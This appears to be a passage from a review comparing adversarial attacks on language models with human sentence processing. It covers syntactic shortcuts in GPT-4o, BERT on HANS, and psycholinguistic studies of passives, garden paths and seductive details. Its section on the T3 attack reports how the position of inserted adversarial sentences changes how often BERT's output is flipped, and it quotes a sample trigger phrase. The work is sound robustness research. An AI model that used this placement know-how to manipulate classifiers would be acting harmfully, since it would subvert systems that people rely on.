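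The experiment's design makes this effect unusually easy to produce. Shaib and colleagues kept the wording vague so that it would not reveal the topic. "Paris has a fundamental association with" could end with France, the Seine or the Eiffel Tower, so the sentence form was one of the few clues to the answer they wanted. The experiment shows that a model can learn to depend on form when form helps predict the answers in its training data, but it does not measure how often this is true of ordinary training data.

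Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. When they reworded instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o classified the sentiment of tweets with 69% accuracy for instruction forms they classed as familiar and 36% for the others. But they classed a form as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, so the "unfamiliar" forms had already failed and would probably fail again with synonyms whatever the cause. The groups also seem to have been small, since GPT-4o's percentages fit about 15 examples in each. The researchers call their explanation of the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they don't know whether either model was trained on the instructions they used.

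### The beginning and end of a text

Wang and colleagues suggest that BERT attends more to the start and end of a paragraph and tends to overlook the middle. They based this on tests in which they moved the sentences that T3 had added. In reviews, T3(Word)'s sentences produced the attacker's target label 82% of the time at the start, 74% at the end and 68% in the middle. In question answering, T3(Sent)'s sentences lowered BERT's F1 to 47.0 at the start, 52.0 at the end and 56.7 in the middle.

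Position therefore mattered in this experiment, but Wang and colleagues did not measure BERT's attention, so the results are consistent with the attention part of the explanation but do not confirm it. The program had also optimised the review sentences for the start and the question-answering sentences for the end, never for the middle. This could explain some of the difference, but not why T3(Sent)'s question-answering sentences worked best at the start. The effect may also depend on the model, since position made almost no difference to the question-answering model that Wang and Bansal trained on SQuAD alone.

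### What people remember of a sentence

Psychologists have studied for decades how people handle changes in form and word order. The experiments described below used ordinary language rather than text altered to fool a classifier, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial examples.

In *Recognition memory for syntactic and semantic aspects of connected discourse*, Sachs (1967) had people listen to short passages, then repeated one sentence from the passage either unchanged, in a different form (such as passive instead of active) or with a different meaning. The test came immediately after the original sentence or after another 80 or 160 syllables. Listeners noticed both kinds of change when the test was immediate. After 80 syllables, they still noticed most changes of meaning but were close to guessing on changes of form.

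According to Long, Johns and Jonathan, most theories of reading hold that people store at least two representations of a text, one of its explicit ideas and one of its overall meaning, or gist. The gist is enough to judge whether a review is favourable, so a reader who judges it after finishing has little need to remember whether "there is no pleasure" came first or last. A classifier does not extract the gist as a separate step unless it learned to do so in training. However, Sachs measured memory, and people can forget a sentence's form even if it slowed them down or confused them as they read.

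### When word order misleads people

Unusual word order sometimes confuses people. Fernanda Ferreira tested this in 2003 by playing recorded sentences to listeners and asking who had done the action or whom it had been done to. Some sentences put the doer first, as English usually does, and others reversed that order, as passives do. Some described likely events, such as a dog biting a man, and others unlikely ones, such as a man biting a dog.

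| Sentence | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| Usual order, likely or unlikely event | 96% |
| Reversed order, likely event | 86% |
| Reversed order, unlikely event | 72% |

Reversing the order therefore raised the error rate from about 4% to 14% even when the event was likely. The errors were systematic. People who heard "The dog was bitten by the man" often answered as though the dog had bitten the man. *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming* (Christianson, Luke and Ferreira, 2010) repeated the test with sentences such as "The angler was caught by the fish" and found the same pattern.

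The difficulty with passive sentences may come after reading them. In four later experiments, people read passives faster than active sentences at the verb and for much of the following phrase, but still made more mistakes when they answered questions. The researchers attribute the mistakes to trouble remembering and using the sentence afterwards, and there is some evidence that working memory plays a part.

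People can also hold on to an interpretation that the rest of the sentence rules out. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first think the man hunted the deer, then reach "ran" and have to start again. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) ran five experiments and found that readers often don't fully correct the first interpretation. After reading a similar sentence in which Jerry played while the violin gathered dust in the attic, some participants still answered yes when asked whether Jerry had played the violin.

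HANS allows a more direct comparison because McCoy and colleagues tested people on some of its pairs. Ninety-five crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. Crowdworkers in another study scored 92% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, so carelessness alone probably does not explain the 76%, and some HANS sentences must be hard to follow.

The crowdworkers found the sentences difficult, but unlike the models, they did not simply treat shared words as a sign of entailment. They were right on 75% of the pairs that were entailments and 77% of those that were not, whereas the models were almost always right on the first kind and usually wrong on the second.

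### What irrelevant text costs a reader

Irrelevant material can also make a text harder to learn from. Educational psychologists use the term "seductive details" for interesting facts that are irrelevant to the point of a lesson, such as a story about a golfer struck by lightning in an explanation of how storms form. Learners tend to remember and understand less of the main material when a lesson includes them.

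An attacker's added phrase, such as "zoning tapping fiennes", should be easier to ignore than a seductive detail because it is shorter, less interesting and obviously out of place. Learners also usually take their test after the lesson, whereas someone judging a review or answering a question about a paragraph can look back at the text. An added sentence that is fluent and on the same subject as the text is more like a seductive detail, because the reader has to work out that it does not matter.

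People can usually recover the meaning of a reworded text and disregard an obvious addition, but both may take effort and cause some mistakes. How much this matters probably depends on the task. A reader who mixes up who did what in a film review will probably still know whether the critic liked the film. In a fact-checking task, the same confusion could reverse the reader's answer, especially if the paraphrase is passive and the claim is surprising. Testing people only on film reviews could miss such mistakes.
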